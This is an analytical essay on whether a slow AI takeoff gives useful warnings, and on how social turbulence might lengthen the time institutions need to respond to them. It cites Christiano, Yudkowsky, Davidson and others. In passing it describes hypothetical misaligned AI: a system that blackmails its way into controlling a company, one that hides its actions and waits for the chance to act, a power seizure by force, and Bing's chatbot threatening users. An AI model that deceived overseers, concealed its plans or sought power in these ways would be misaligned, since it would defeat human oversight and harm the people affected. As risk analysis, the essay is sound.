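# Slow AI takeoff, social disruption and the capacity to act on warnings

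## What is a slow takeoff, and why is it expected to give useful warnings?

In discussions of AI risk, a takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Much of the disagreement about takeoffs concerns what the world looks like before the most powerful systems arrive. In a slow takeoff, weaker but already powerful AI changes the world first, and by the time a dangerous system exists, machines already do a good share of the world's work and research. In a sudden takeoff, which much of the literature calls fast or hard, little changes on a large scale beforehand. Many people find a slow takeoff reassuring because gradual change should give the world some warning before anything irreversible happens.

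The dispute over takeoff speed goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on keeping advanced AI in line with human aims. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the two positions. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with one invention making the next possible over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected the transition to take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side about ten years later.

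### Christiano's test

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the gradualist view a form that events could contradict. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled over a one-year interval, and likewise that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. An economy that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

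| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly today's pace) | about 3% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano's prediction requires a complete four-year doubling, meaning that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, even a sudden takeoff would fit the prediction, because if output doubles in one year, it also at least doubles over any four years of growth that include that year. Suppose growth runs at 6, 12, 24 and 48 percent in successive years and then reaches 100 percent. Output has multiplied by about 2.2 by the end of the fourth year, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth had instead stayed at 3 percent for those four years and then jumped to 100, output would have risen by only about 13 percent beforehand, and the takeoff would count as sudden.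 But even in the slow case, it takes only about five years to go from familiar growth rates to an economy that doubles in a year.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks people can usually build a somewhat worse version of a thing before they can build the thing itself, and a somewhat worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy. Yudkowsky disputes the second claim in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat about Christiano's essay. He argues that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect, since chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design and have got nowhere near the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies will be optimising AI for usefulness all along and will not pass up a cheap tenfold improvement. Christiano seems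 to have the better argument about chimpanzees, but that doesn't settle whether takeoff will be slow, and he himself left about a one in three chance of a sudden one.

Yudkowsky also expects regulators to keep useful AI out of much of the economy, so growth might stay near 5 percent until the world ends. Other writers also doubt that economic output is the right thing to watch.

### Smooth does not mean late

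How smoothly very powerful AI arrives is a separate question from timelines, the field's word for how long it will be until such AI exists. Someone could expect either a smooth or a sudden arrival on any timeline. Timeline estimates have moved a good deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the latest large expert survey gave a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, thirteen years earlier than a survey taken one year before. The same survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, so the estimates depend heavily on what counts as arrival. Some leaders of AI companies say one to four years.

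The word "slow" makes it easy to confuse how smooth a takeoff is with how long it takes. Raymond Arnold, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, complains about this in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. He had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. Christiano, who in Arnold's account popularised the term, added to the confusion because he expected both smoother progress and longer timelines. Arnold himself weakly expects that a smooth takeoff would, on average, be over sooner.

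His reason is easiest to see on a chart of AI capability over time. The smooth curve starts to rise early and steepens steadily, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. The sharp curve keeps a gentle slope for years, because nobody makes serious use of AI in AI development until near the end, and then it turns almost straight up. The smooth curve therefore reaches any given level of capability first. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* shows the same pair of curves, with the "slow" line above the "fast" one at every point.

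Yudkowsky thinks Arnold's drawing is wrong. In his version, the slow line begins to rise only a little before the fast one peaks, and it tops out later. Arnold compares two worlds that would otherwise reach the dangerous level at about the same time, but one gets useful AI early and uses it for further research. Yudkowsky denies that there is any such shared date, because how soon superintelligence comes within reach depends on how intelligence scales, which is what they disagree about. Neither drawing supports the everyday reading, in which "slow" means that everyone has plenty of time.

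Arnold prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", because he fears that policymakers who hear "slow" will worry less about how soon advanced AI could arrive. An older usage adds to the confusion. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. Bostrom would call the half-decade takeoff in the worked example above, which passes Christiano's test, moderate at most.

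The researcher Tom Davidson used an economic model of takeoff to estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs (weighted by economic value) to being able to do all of them, and a year or less after that to become far better than people. The model has sixteen main parameters, most of them educated guesses, so its central estimate deserves only modest weight. But it does show that progress can be continuous and still leave very little time.

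### Warnings and warning shots

A warning is an event or finding that gives good reason to expect a later AI catastrophe while people can still prevent it. A warning shot is a warning that does visible harm.

Writers use "warning shot" in several ways. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by making people more worried about the next one, and uses "warning sign" for anything milder that has the same effect. *Preparing for a warning shot* applies it to a public display of misalignment that does not cause an existential catastrophe, where misalignment means that an AI acts on aims its makers did not intend. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo requires the event to make a substantial fraction of governments,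 researchers and other relevant people much more worried about existential risk from AI. Under his definition, an event counts only if people take it seriously, so it is impossible to ask whether they will take a warning shot seriously. It is better to define the event separately from the reaction.

If a developer tested a new model before release and found that it could plan and carry out a serious cyberattack with no human help, that would be a clear warning even though nobody had been harmed. Kokotajlo imagines a kind of system that has bad aims but is only about as clever as a very clever politician. If such a system blackmailed its way into control of a large company, ruined a lot of people and then got caught, that would also be a clear warning shot.

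Real cases tend to be less clear. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thought the episode showed why warning shots would not have the effect people hope for. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes him as saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person saw an early case of an AI turning on its users, while another saw a small bug that Microsoft could patch. People can always interpret a warning shot as a minor problem, because by definition the worst has not happened.

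The term "warning shot" also wrongly suggests that someone intends to warn. A soldier or a ship's captain fires a warning shot on purpose, to tell the other side to stop. An AI warning shot is an accident, or a failed attempt at something worse, so no one will repeat the message if people miss it. The word "warning" on its own suggests intent less strongly.

To be useful, a warning must also come before the point of no return. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* distinguishes this point from extinction itself, since it may come earlier and people could pass it without noticing, perhaps while quite content. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the catastrophe it warns of.

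### The continuity argument

The reassuring case for gradual progress then goes like this.

1. AI capability grows in small steps, so a somewhat weaker system comes before any system that could cause a catastrophe.
2. The weaker system fails in similar ways, and does less damage when it fails.
3. People are already using it or testing it, and they see the failures.
4. Developers and governments put things right, by mending the system, regulating it or slowing down, before anyone builds the system whose failure would be final.

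OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made the best-known public case for this. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written in 2023 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people) "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", to adapt the economy and to put regulation in place. By releasing weaker versions first, the company hoped to avoid situations in which the world gets only one chance. A later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, said OpenAI had once pictured AGI as a single moment and so had held back its GPT-2 language model, with more caution than the model's abilities warranted. The company now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of systems, with people learning from each how to make the next one safe, and it concluded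 that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputed that account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he replied that the staged release of GPT-2 was already gradual deployment, done carefully. His point is fair, because a company can release systems in steps and still hold some back, and the continuity argument does not by itself establish how quickly to release them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, objected in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that OpenAI's description of a continuous process left its expected pace unclear, which is the confusion Arnold described.

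Altman sorted the possible futures into four boxes, short or long timelines crossed with slow or fast takeoff, and said that many at OpenAI thought the safest was short timelines with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning from outside, though its two writers say that neither of them fully believes it. Few companies are at the frontier now, so they could still coordinate. Waiting might also let unused computing power pile up (an "overhang"), so that a later breakthrough would produce a jump in capabilities. And a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and regulators, who mostly respond to things that have already happened, have something to respond to. One commenter answered that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends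 mostly on the technology. The writers largely conceded this, which removes a good part of the case for hurrying but doesn't affect the claim that a gradual takeoff would be safer if it came.

That claim assumes that gradual gains in capability will produce small failures before large ones, which is its weak point. Yudkowsky accepts that something continuous can always be found in a technology's history, but he denies that its failures must also grow gradually. He argues that an AI able to hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to behave and wait, while one able to hide everything would have reason to act, so the failures that matter most might come without smaller ones first. He adds that the September 11 attacks did not require an earlier attack a tenth as bad. By contrast, *Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to think the old assumption that there would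 be no warnings is weaker than it was. Developers keep changing their models' weights, and a model with uneven abilities could easily misjudge when to act and get caught. Some warnings therefore look likely, but they may not concern the failure that ends up mattering.

If warnings do come, the argument also requires the lead time to exceed the response time, which is how long institutions take to get from a warning to a measure that works. Gradual progress plausibly lengthens the lead time. People who are reassured by this mostly take the response time as given, assuming that the governments and companies that receive the warning will have the same attention, money and habits of cooperation as they do now.

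The fourth step of the continuity argument assumes that when the warning comes, society will be about as able to notice it, believe it, decide on a response and carry it out as it is in quiet times. Proponents seldom defend this assumption, and gradual progress itself makes it doubtful. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* still considers a slow takeoff more likely to end well on balance, but observes that in such a world everything is already very strange before the gravest danger appears. OpenAI has recognized part of this problem. It lists societal disruption among the ways AI could go wrong, and in 2023 it said that economic disruption or an unsafe race could lead it to change its plans for releasing models. Its *AI progress and recommendations* concedes that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways". But OpenAI treats disruption mainly as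 a harm in its own right or a reason to adjust releases, and much less as something that could wear down the people who are supposed to respond. Christiano allowed that the world could still fail to respond well.

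## Why might those warnings be harder to act on?

In the slow takeoff Christiano pictured, the world would still change very quickly over a few years, so he warned in 2018 that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance". He also expected everything to be "already going crazy" by the time people's plans for advanced AI came into play, and he wanted them to plan with that in mind. Many of them instead pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to make world domination possible.

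He took this mainly as a reason to prepare. It is also the start of an argument against taking much comfort from a slow takeoff:

1. In a slow takeoff, AI has large effects on work, politics and relations between states before the most dangerous systems exist.
2. Those effects reduce the capacity to act, which is the ability of governments and developers to notice a warning, believe it, decide on a response and carry it out.
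3. The warnings that matter most arrive during that period.
4. So the warnings are worth less than the continuity argument supposes.

We can call the disruption in the first premise turbulence. It covers labour shocks, intense competition and strained institutions that AI causes before the most dangerous systems arrive.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a slow takeoff is one in which weaker AI changes the world first. But that definition concerns AI's effects, which can lag far behind its abilities. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson distinguishes the capabilities takeoff, the rise in what AI systems can do, from the impact takeoff, the rise in their effects on the world. In his extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of almost the whole economy until a misaligned system takes power by force. Capabilities might have risen smoothly for years in that world without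 disrupting society.

Where the effects do come first, their size can be measured by economic growth, as Davidson does. He treats growth of 5 percent a year, if new technology is driving it, as a good sign that "crazy stuff is happening", and at 20 percent he expects people to be struggling to keep up. The world economy last grew by more than 5 percent in a year in 2006, and the fastest past doubling of world output that he lists took fifteen years, ending in 1977. Christiano's four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, so any takeoff that passes Christiano's test includes a period of growth close to the rate at which Davidson expects people to struggle.

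CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes the rise of capabilities in a slow takeoff as "steady but manageable" and suggests that it might lead to economic growth of 10 to 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the economy doubles in under three years. The world's institutions have never had to work under such conditions, so Davidson's threshold is a guess, but it seems more plausible than CeSIA's view that the change would be manageable.

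There is a reason to expect the third premise to hold. A system can provide a convincing warning only if it is capable enough to do something alarming, and companies will want to use a system that capable in as many places as they can. The same generation of AI would then produce both the warnings and the disruption. Some warnings would come earlier, though. A developer's tests might reveal a dangerous ability months before there were any economic effects, and Davidson himself notes that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. Society might still be fairly calm when such a warning came, but there would be no visible harm to back it up.

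A 2020 essay on how takeoff speeds affect the chance of a bad outcome set out much of the second premise. Its writer thought mass unemployment was possible well before superhuman AI, and observed that it has often led to unrest. Today's work on institutions or public policy might be irrelevant by the time it is needed, because the world could change a great deal and particular organisations might not survive in a useful form. The writer still preferred a slow takeoff, but thought a society would need a good deal of "institutional and cultural competence (and/or luck)" to gain the benefits of one. This conclusion is milder than it may first appear, because warnings could lose some of their value and still be very useful.

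### How turbulence could get in the way

Davidson counts it as a disadvantage of a faster takeoff that fewer people would be paying attention when the evidence of danger came. In a slow takeoff plenty of people would be watching AI, but they would see so many problems that the first sign of a system pursuing its own aims could look like another software fault. Long use also makes people less suspicious, and those who have relied on AI for years may come to treat it like a calculator. The 2020 essay's writer suspects a trap behind every apparent blunder by a much stronger chess player, but never checks a calculator's arithmetic by hand, and so would certainly miss a calculator that was occasionally and subtly wrong.

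People can miss some warnings even without social disruption. In the published chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky imagines an early system that only partly understands its situation and avoids a few things its operators would object to. He expects the operators to be pleased with it. They would mistake a warning for good behaviour, probably even in calm times.

People also have to believe the warnings, and gradual progress may make that less likely even when nothing goes wrong. The 2020 essay describes two ways people might get used to AI. They might come to see it like nuclear power, which everybody knows needs extensive safety measures. Or they might dismiss every concern as alarmist, which the essay considers more plausible. It doesn't treat that reaction as entirely unreasonable, since each more capable system that does no great harm is some evidence that the next one won't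 either.

People can also come to believe a warning quickly. The post *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses the Soviet satellite Sputnik as an example of institutions responding to shocks more than to forecasts. The American public and policymakers grasped at once that if the Soviets could put a satellite in orbit, they could perhaps put up a larger one with nuclear warheads. Less than a year after the launch, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. If the post is right about institutions, turbulence makes warnings harder to believe, because when shocks come every few weeks, no single one is likely to stand out as Sputnik did.

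People would also disagree about what the shocks meant. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that prominent AI researchers, including Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, already range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic, and that money shapes a good part of the debate. He also remarks that when companies lay people off, whether AI was the cause matters less than whom or what the public blames. After a warning, people might likewise agree that something had gone badly wrong but blame a careless firm or a foreign government.

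The United States responded to Sputnik by speeding up research, so a society can believe a warning and still respond in a way that makes the danger worse. *Catastrophe through Chaos* describes how decisions might be made in a turbulent run-up to catastrophe. AI progress keeps getting faster, and many people know what is at stake, but they must choose under time pressure and uncertainty while many things threaten to go wrong at once, including rogue AI, international conflict and a concentration of power. Each person or government behaves plausibly, given what they know and want, and afterwards it is hard to name the one thing that went wrong. A warning about a particular system would be one of many concerns. A government considering whether to shut the system down may also fear a war and an economic slump, and a shutdown could make either more likely. Fear of rivals would add to its reluctance.

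By then, many people would also lose something if AI were restricted. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers as well as the entrepreneurs themselves, facing "anti-AI radicals" who know the technology mostly through lost jobs or lost independence. The 2020 essay raises a related doubt about whether a society that depends on AI would give it up. Most of its examples of technologies that people voluntarily gave up had either already caused visible harm or offered no great advantage. An AI system that half the economy runs on, and that has so far alarmed people without causing visible harm, would fit neither description.

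Carrying out a decision may take longest. According to Yudkowsky, scientists now need only about a day to design a vaccine, and bureaucracy causes the delay after that, so an AI that did the design work in an hour would hardly speed anything up. One hopeful reply to the second premise is that AI will strengthen institutions as well as strain them. It may well help officials analyse a problem and draft a rule, but it helps much less if the delay lies in hearings, budgets, courts and negotiations. Plans may also become outdated before officials can carry them out. Davidson notes that in a slower takeoff, AI systems short of human level have more time to transform the world, for instance by shifting the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. He suggests that this might favour building up influence in general over making specific plans.

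Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, has compared the whole sequence to the Covid-19 pandemic, in which many governments lost a month after being warned. Yudkowsky draws a harsher lesson from the pandemic in his reply to Christiano, who had written that powerful AI would emerge in a world where everyone was probably "already freaking out". Yudkowsky answered that the world had freaked out about Covid too, in its own way, yet the American drug regulator still moved slowly and rich countries were in no hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had their own doses. He thought Christiano was imagining a public that would react like his own friends.

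He presented this as a general complaint about the essay, with no bearing on whether takeoff would be fast or slow. But it is a problem for both sides of the argument about warnings. If institutions are that slow in ordinary times, the continuity argument is in trouble even without turbulence. Turbulence also matters less if they have little capacity to lose. The second premise matters most if institutions can use a warning in quiet times but would lose that ability in a crowded decade.

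### Lead time and response time

Damage at any of these steps matters only if it makes the response time longer than the lead time. If the four steps happen one after another, the response time is the sum of their durations. Suppose a calm society takes 2 months to notice a warning, 4 to believe it, 3 to decide and 3 to carry out the decision. Its response time is then 12 months. All figures in this example are invented.

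| Case | Lead time (months) | Response time (months) | Time to spare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff, calm society | 3 | 12 | −9 | fails |
| Slow takeoff, calm society | 36 | 12 | 24 | succeeds |
| Slow takeoff, turbulent society | 36 | 24 | 12 | succeeds |
| Slow takeoff, very turbulent society | 36 | 48 | −12 | fails |

In the third row, turbulence has doubled the response time to 24 months. The delay need not be spread evenly, and perhaps it now takes 3 months to notice the warning, 12 to believe it, 6 to decide what to do and 3 to act. That is a serious loss of capacity, but the response still arrives with a year to spare. Turbulence would make the response too late only if it used up all 24 months that a calm society would have had to spare.

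Turbulence would have to delay the response even more to make a slow takeoff worse than a sudden one. The slow takeoff added 33 months of lead time, so turbulence would have to add more than 33 months of response time. In the last row it adds 36, and the response comes 12 months late instead of 9. Anyone making this argument therefore has to show that AI disruption will slow governments down by more than the extra time a gradual takeoff gives them. That is a much larger claim than that disruption will slow them down at all, which is quite easy to believe.

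The table simplifies by treating the lead time as a known number, when nobody who receives a warning will know how long they have. Suppose the lead time in a slow takeoff is equally likely to be anything from 12 to 60 months, which still averages 36. A response that takes 12 months is then always in time, one that takes 24 months is in time in three cases out of four, and one that takes 48 months in one case out of four. A longer response time therefore lowers the chance of acting in time well before it exceeds the average lead time. The odds are still better than in a sudden takeoff. If that gives at most 6 months, a 12-month response never succeeds, while in a slow takeoff even the very turbulent society has a one-in-four chance.

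The condition also applies to each measure separately. A company can withdraw a model in days if it wants to, whereas an international agreement on computing power could take years. Turbulence might leave the quick measures largely unaffected but make the slow ones unachievable. A society could then keep stopping individual systems without ever adopting the rules that would stop the next one.

### Would a sudden takeoff in a calm world be better?

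If turbulence damages the capacity to act, a sudden takeoff has the advantage of leaving that capacity intact. But in the first row of the table, institutions have only three months, and even those in good order couldn't do much in that time unless they had settled most of the response beforehand. They would have had longer to do so if Arnold is right that a sharp takeoff tends to come later than a smooth one, but those would be quiet years in which little seemed to call for a plan.

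The 2020 essay identifies a more practical advantage of sudden danger, which is that it may have a clear threshold. Before the first atomic bomb, physicists studied whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and researchers later studied fears of a catastrophe at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In each case there was a particular moment to worry about, when somebody would set off the bomb or switch on the machine. When capabilities grow slowly, the writer thought, researchers are more likely to take each small step without carefully weighing the risk. The risks of many small steps can add up to a large one. Fifty steps that each carry an independent 1 percent chance of disaster carry about a 40 percent chance between them.

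These precedents are only partly encouraging. Both studies were reassuring, so nobody knows whether the projects would have stopped otherwise, and the physicists found only that a runaway reaction was not "likely". However, according to the essay, engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a danger before it becomes a catastrophe. In a sudden takeoff, the outcome may depend on whether one fairly small team is careful, whereas a slow takeoff gives outsiders time to see where a project is heading and impose some control.

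One reader of Christiano's essay argued that a slow takeoff is worse in at least one respect. Making an AI safe probably reduces its capability. In a sudden takeoff, the first powerful system, if it is safe, competes only with humans and can stop anyone from building an unsafe one. In a slow takeoff, several very powerful systems would exist at once, some of them probably unsafe, and the safe ones would have to compete despite this handicap. A later version of the objection added that success would then depend on institutions preventing unsafe systems, or quickly shutting them down, until the safe ones had pulled ahead. Together with the argument about turbulence, this implies that institutions would have to do more in a slow takeoff than in a sudden one, during the years when they were least able to.

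Christiano agreed that neither case is strictly easier, since some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. He expected the real world to be messier than either picture, so he put more trust in a plan that works in several simple situations than in a collection of plans that each work in one. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether one case is easier most of the time. The objection also assumes that the first safe system would be willing to police everyone else. The 2020 essay doubts this, because a benevolent AI built to respect human independence and curiosity might well not prevent people from creating a dangerous one. If the first safe system won't police others, a sudden takeoff loses much of its advantage, and the danger from later projects remains in both cases.

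### Is speed the real source of the turbulence?

Turbulence has so far appeared as a drawback of slow takeoff, but economists who study rapid AI progress tend to associate it with speed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI systems sped up AI research so much that progress kept accelerating without any growth in researchers or computing power. They think it plausible that a faster transition does more harm, as some economists argue happened with the "China Shock", the surge of Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing workers. Regulators, legal systems and democratic procedures might lag behind. Political elites might temporarily gain much more real power and use it to capture institutions. Sudden jumps in capability would also leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place.

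If all this is right, gradual progress gives both a longer lead time and a shorter response time. But the evidence is thin. The argument takes up a few hedged paragraphs at the end of a paper about something else. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate how fast transition costs rise, and on institutional lag they cite two books on existential risk and no data. Still, it is hard to dispute that people and institutions usually cope better with the same total change when it is spread over thirty years rather than three.

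That refutes the idea that slowness itself does the damage, but the argument about warnings does not depend on that idea. Christiano defines a "slow" takeoff by the order of events, however few years they take. A takeoff lasting decades would probably strain institutions far less and would give them a long time to prepare. A takeoff lasting hours would not disrupt institutions beforehand, but they would be too slow to help. The problem is greatest in between, where change is fast enough to overwhelm people and starts early enough to do so before the most dangerous systems exist. Many of the takeoffs that AI researchers now call slow or continuous fall in that range. So someone can consistently want AI progress to go more slowly and take little comfort from a prediction of "slow takeoff".

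In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought expects the world to face a series of large challenges during such a period, on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are designed for, with no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". According to the continuity argument, smooth progress would allow something close to slow trial and error. But smooth progress doesn't help people much if the next system arrives before they have finished learning from the last one's failures.

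How near this is depends partly on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Based on a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues think this acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. They estimate that it would become so once each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many AI benchmarks, makes AI research about 15 percent more productive. In 2026, engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its models made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent for each of the 16 points the models had gained since early 2025. The true figure is probably lower, since the engineers were judging their own work. But the gain per point has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future.

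They also list political resistance among the things that could stop an acceleration even if it were technically possible. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over the previous three years totalled 85 billion dollars. In this case turbulence is slowing AI development, a possibility the argument about warnings does not yet account for.

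Jedlička thinks people are unlikely to lose control of society to AI bit by bit while putting up little resistance, as scenarios of gradual disempowerment suggest, given how they have behaved before. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He expects that the mere approach of very powerful AI could set off an upheaval strong enough to redirect how people develop and govern the technology, which he calls a "social singularity". It might curb AI so much that the most powerful systems never arrive. It might also fail to do so, with the warnings ignored and the pessimists proved right too late for anyone to act. Jedlička doesn't say which is more likely. He considers such upheavals notoriously hard to foresee and offers his historical cases only as aids to thinking. He notes that the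 Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived effect.

His point changes the calculation, because turbulence can lengthen the lead time as well as the response time. The very turbulent society needs 48 months to respond and has a lead time of 36. If public anger delays the dangerous system by 18 months, the lead time becomes 54 months and the response arrives with six months to spare. This can work even if nobody understands the warning, because residents who stop a data centre delay the systems it would have been used to train, whatever their reasons. But protest is a crude way to delay AI, and the delay may not last. Governments can suppress a protest movement, which Jedlička thinks could entrench the existing order for decades, and developers can build in a country where nobody is able to object.

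He also suggests that turbulence might begin earlier. It would show up in Davidson's growth figures only once AI had changed the economy, but a society reacting to what it expects from AI could be in turmoil while those figures still looked ordinary.

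## Does the disruption come before the most dangerous systems?

The argument about turbulence starts from the claim that AI will have large effects on work, politics and relations between states before the most dangerous systems arrive. Christiano expects this order because a slightly weaker AI would come first and already be valuable. In 2018 he expected AI that makes the world economy grow by about 50 percent a year to come before AI that makes it grow by 100 percent, and he guessed that the gap would be years, not months or decades.

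Hardly anyone disputes that weaker AI systems will come before the most dangerous ones. Yudkowsky grants that even the first nuclear reactor, at the University of Chicago, had a precursor, since an hour before the pile went critical there was a pile that almost did. But a precursor that lasts an hour changes nothing in the outside world. Whether disruption comes first therefore depends on how long the weaker systems are around and how much people do with them in that time.

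### Davidson's estimate of the interval

Tom Davidson built a detailed model to estimate that period. He measures training in effective compute, which is the computation in a training run adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling the efficiency counts the same as doubling the chips. His estimate of the length of a takeoff depends on two guesses. One is the difficulty gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily do every cognitive task than AI that can readily do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. The other is how fast developers add effective compute. If the gap is a factor of *G* and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, crossing the gap takes log *G* / log *g* years.

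| Davidson's case | Difficulty gap | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100 times | about 6 months |
| Median | about 3,000 times | about 20 times | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million times | about 3 times | about 16 years |

None of these cases involves a sudden jump. Elsewhere Davidson uses a median gap of 10,000 times. His probabilities for how long it takes to cross the gap are similarly broad, at about 10 percent for under three months, 25 percent for under a year, 50 percent for under three years and 80 percent for under ten. He calls these probabilities "very much in flux".

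He expects effective compute to grow faster during the crossing than it does now, partly because AI will do some of the research. By the time AI can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, he thinks it will have automated 20 to 40 percent of the tasks in AI research, which would speed up that research by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8. In his simulations, this feedback shortens the crossing by a factor of about 2.5.

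These figures describe what AI can do, and Davidson expects its use to lag behind. If AI stays under human control, he guesses that it would take about ten years to go from doing 20 percent of tasks to doing more than 95 percent, since firms need time to reorganise, workers will resist, and many people will be reluctant to hand over decisions. If use began on the same day as the ability and spread evenly, AI would be doing a little over 40 percent of cognitive tasks when it became able to do them all. Use would probably start later, so the real share would be lower, but even a share far below 40 percent could put a lot of people out of work.

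Davidson also estimated about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when a system first became able to disempower humanity. Adding $3 trillion corresponds to automating about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and he expects AI to be able to do more than 60 percent before it is that dangerous. His estimate implies about an 85 percent chance that at least $3 trillion a year of economic impact comes first, though he is less confident in it than in his other estimates. Six percent is also a low threshold, and whether people would find that much automation disruptive depends on whether it took two years or fifteen.

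The model originally put full automation of the economy at about 2040. In 2025 another researcher, with comments from Davidson, updated the model and moved that date to about 2030. One reason was that effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with the roughly 2.5-fold growth the original model assumed. The other was a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. In the update's central scenario, AI can do 20 percent of those tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027, and nearly all economic work by the end of 2028. The researcher expected most of society to become aware of the prospect of very powerful AI in 2026, with mass layoffs that companies in some industries would openly attribute to AI.

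More recently, Davidson and Houlden (2025) studied the end of the interval in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They consider a company that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant and ask how far AI could progress through better software alone. Each time the software doubles in quality, the time to the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)), where *r* is the returns to research effort and *p* reflects the waste when many researchers work in parallel. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up. With their median *r* of 1.2 and, for illustration, a *p* of 0.3, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. With an *r* of 0.8 and the same *p*, each takes about 5 percent more.

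Their median guess is that software progress would start at eight times its recent pace. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that the company would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. The inputs are mostly guesswork, and they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It also assumes that nobody pauses to check what the systems are doing. But if it is roughly right, the last stretch of progress would be too quick for labour markets to react to, and little of it would need to happen outside the company's computers. Any social disruption that made it harder to act on a warning would have to come from the weaker systems before it.

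### Could the danger come before the growth?

Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5 percent until the world ends. He argues that world output tends to stay on trend, and that only an AI strong enough to get past bureaucracy could change that. If he is right, there will be little disruption for warnings to get lost in, but his reasons for expecting calm are also reasons to expect few useful warnings. Anyone who accepts those reasons has to give up both the worry about disruption and the continuity argument.

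But his examples of what bureaucracy delays are vaccines and self-driving cars, which regulators control. A firm needs no permission to hire fewer junior programmers. So some disruption can happen despite the barriers he has in mind, even if it never shows up in world output.

Daniel Kokotajlo's objection is more moderate. He thinks what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this may well come before growth picks up. Both follow from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays, so he sees no reason why they should coincide. Speeding up the whole economy takes cheap AI in millions of workplaces. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. Power can also change hands in less time than many products need to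 win a market, as it did when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

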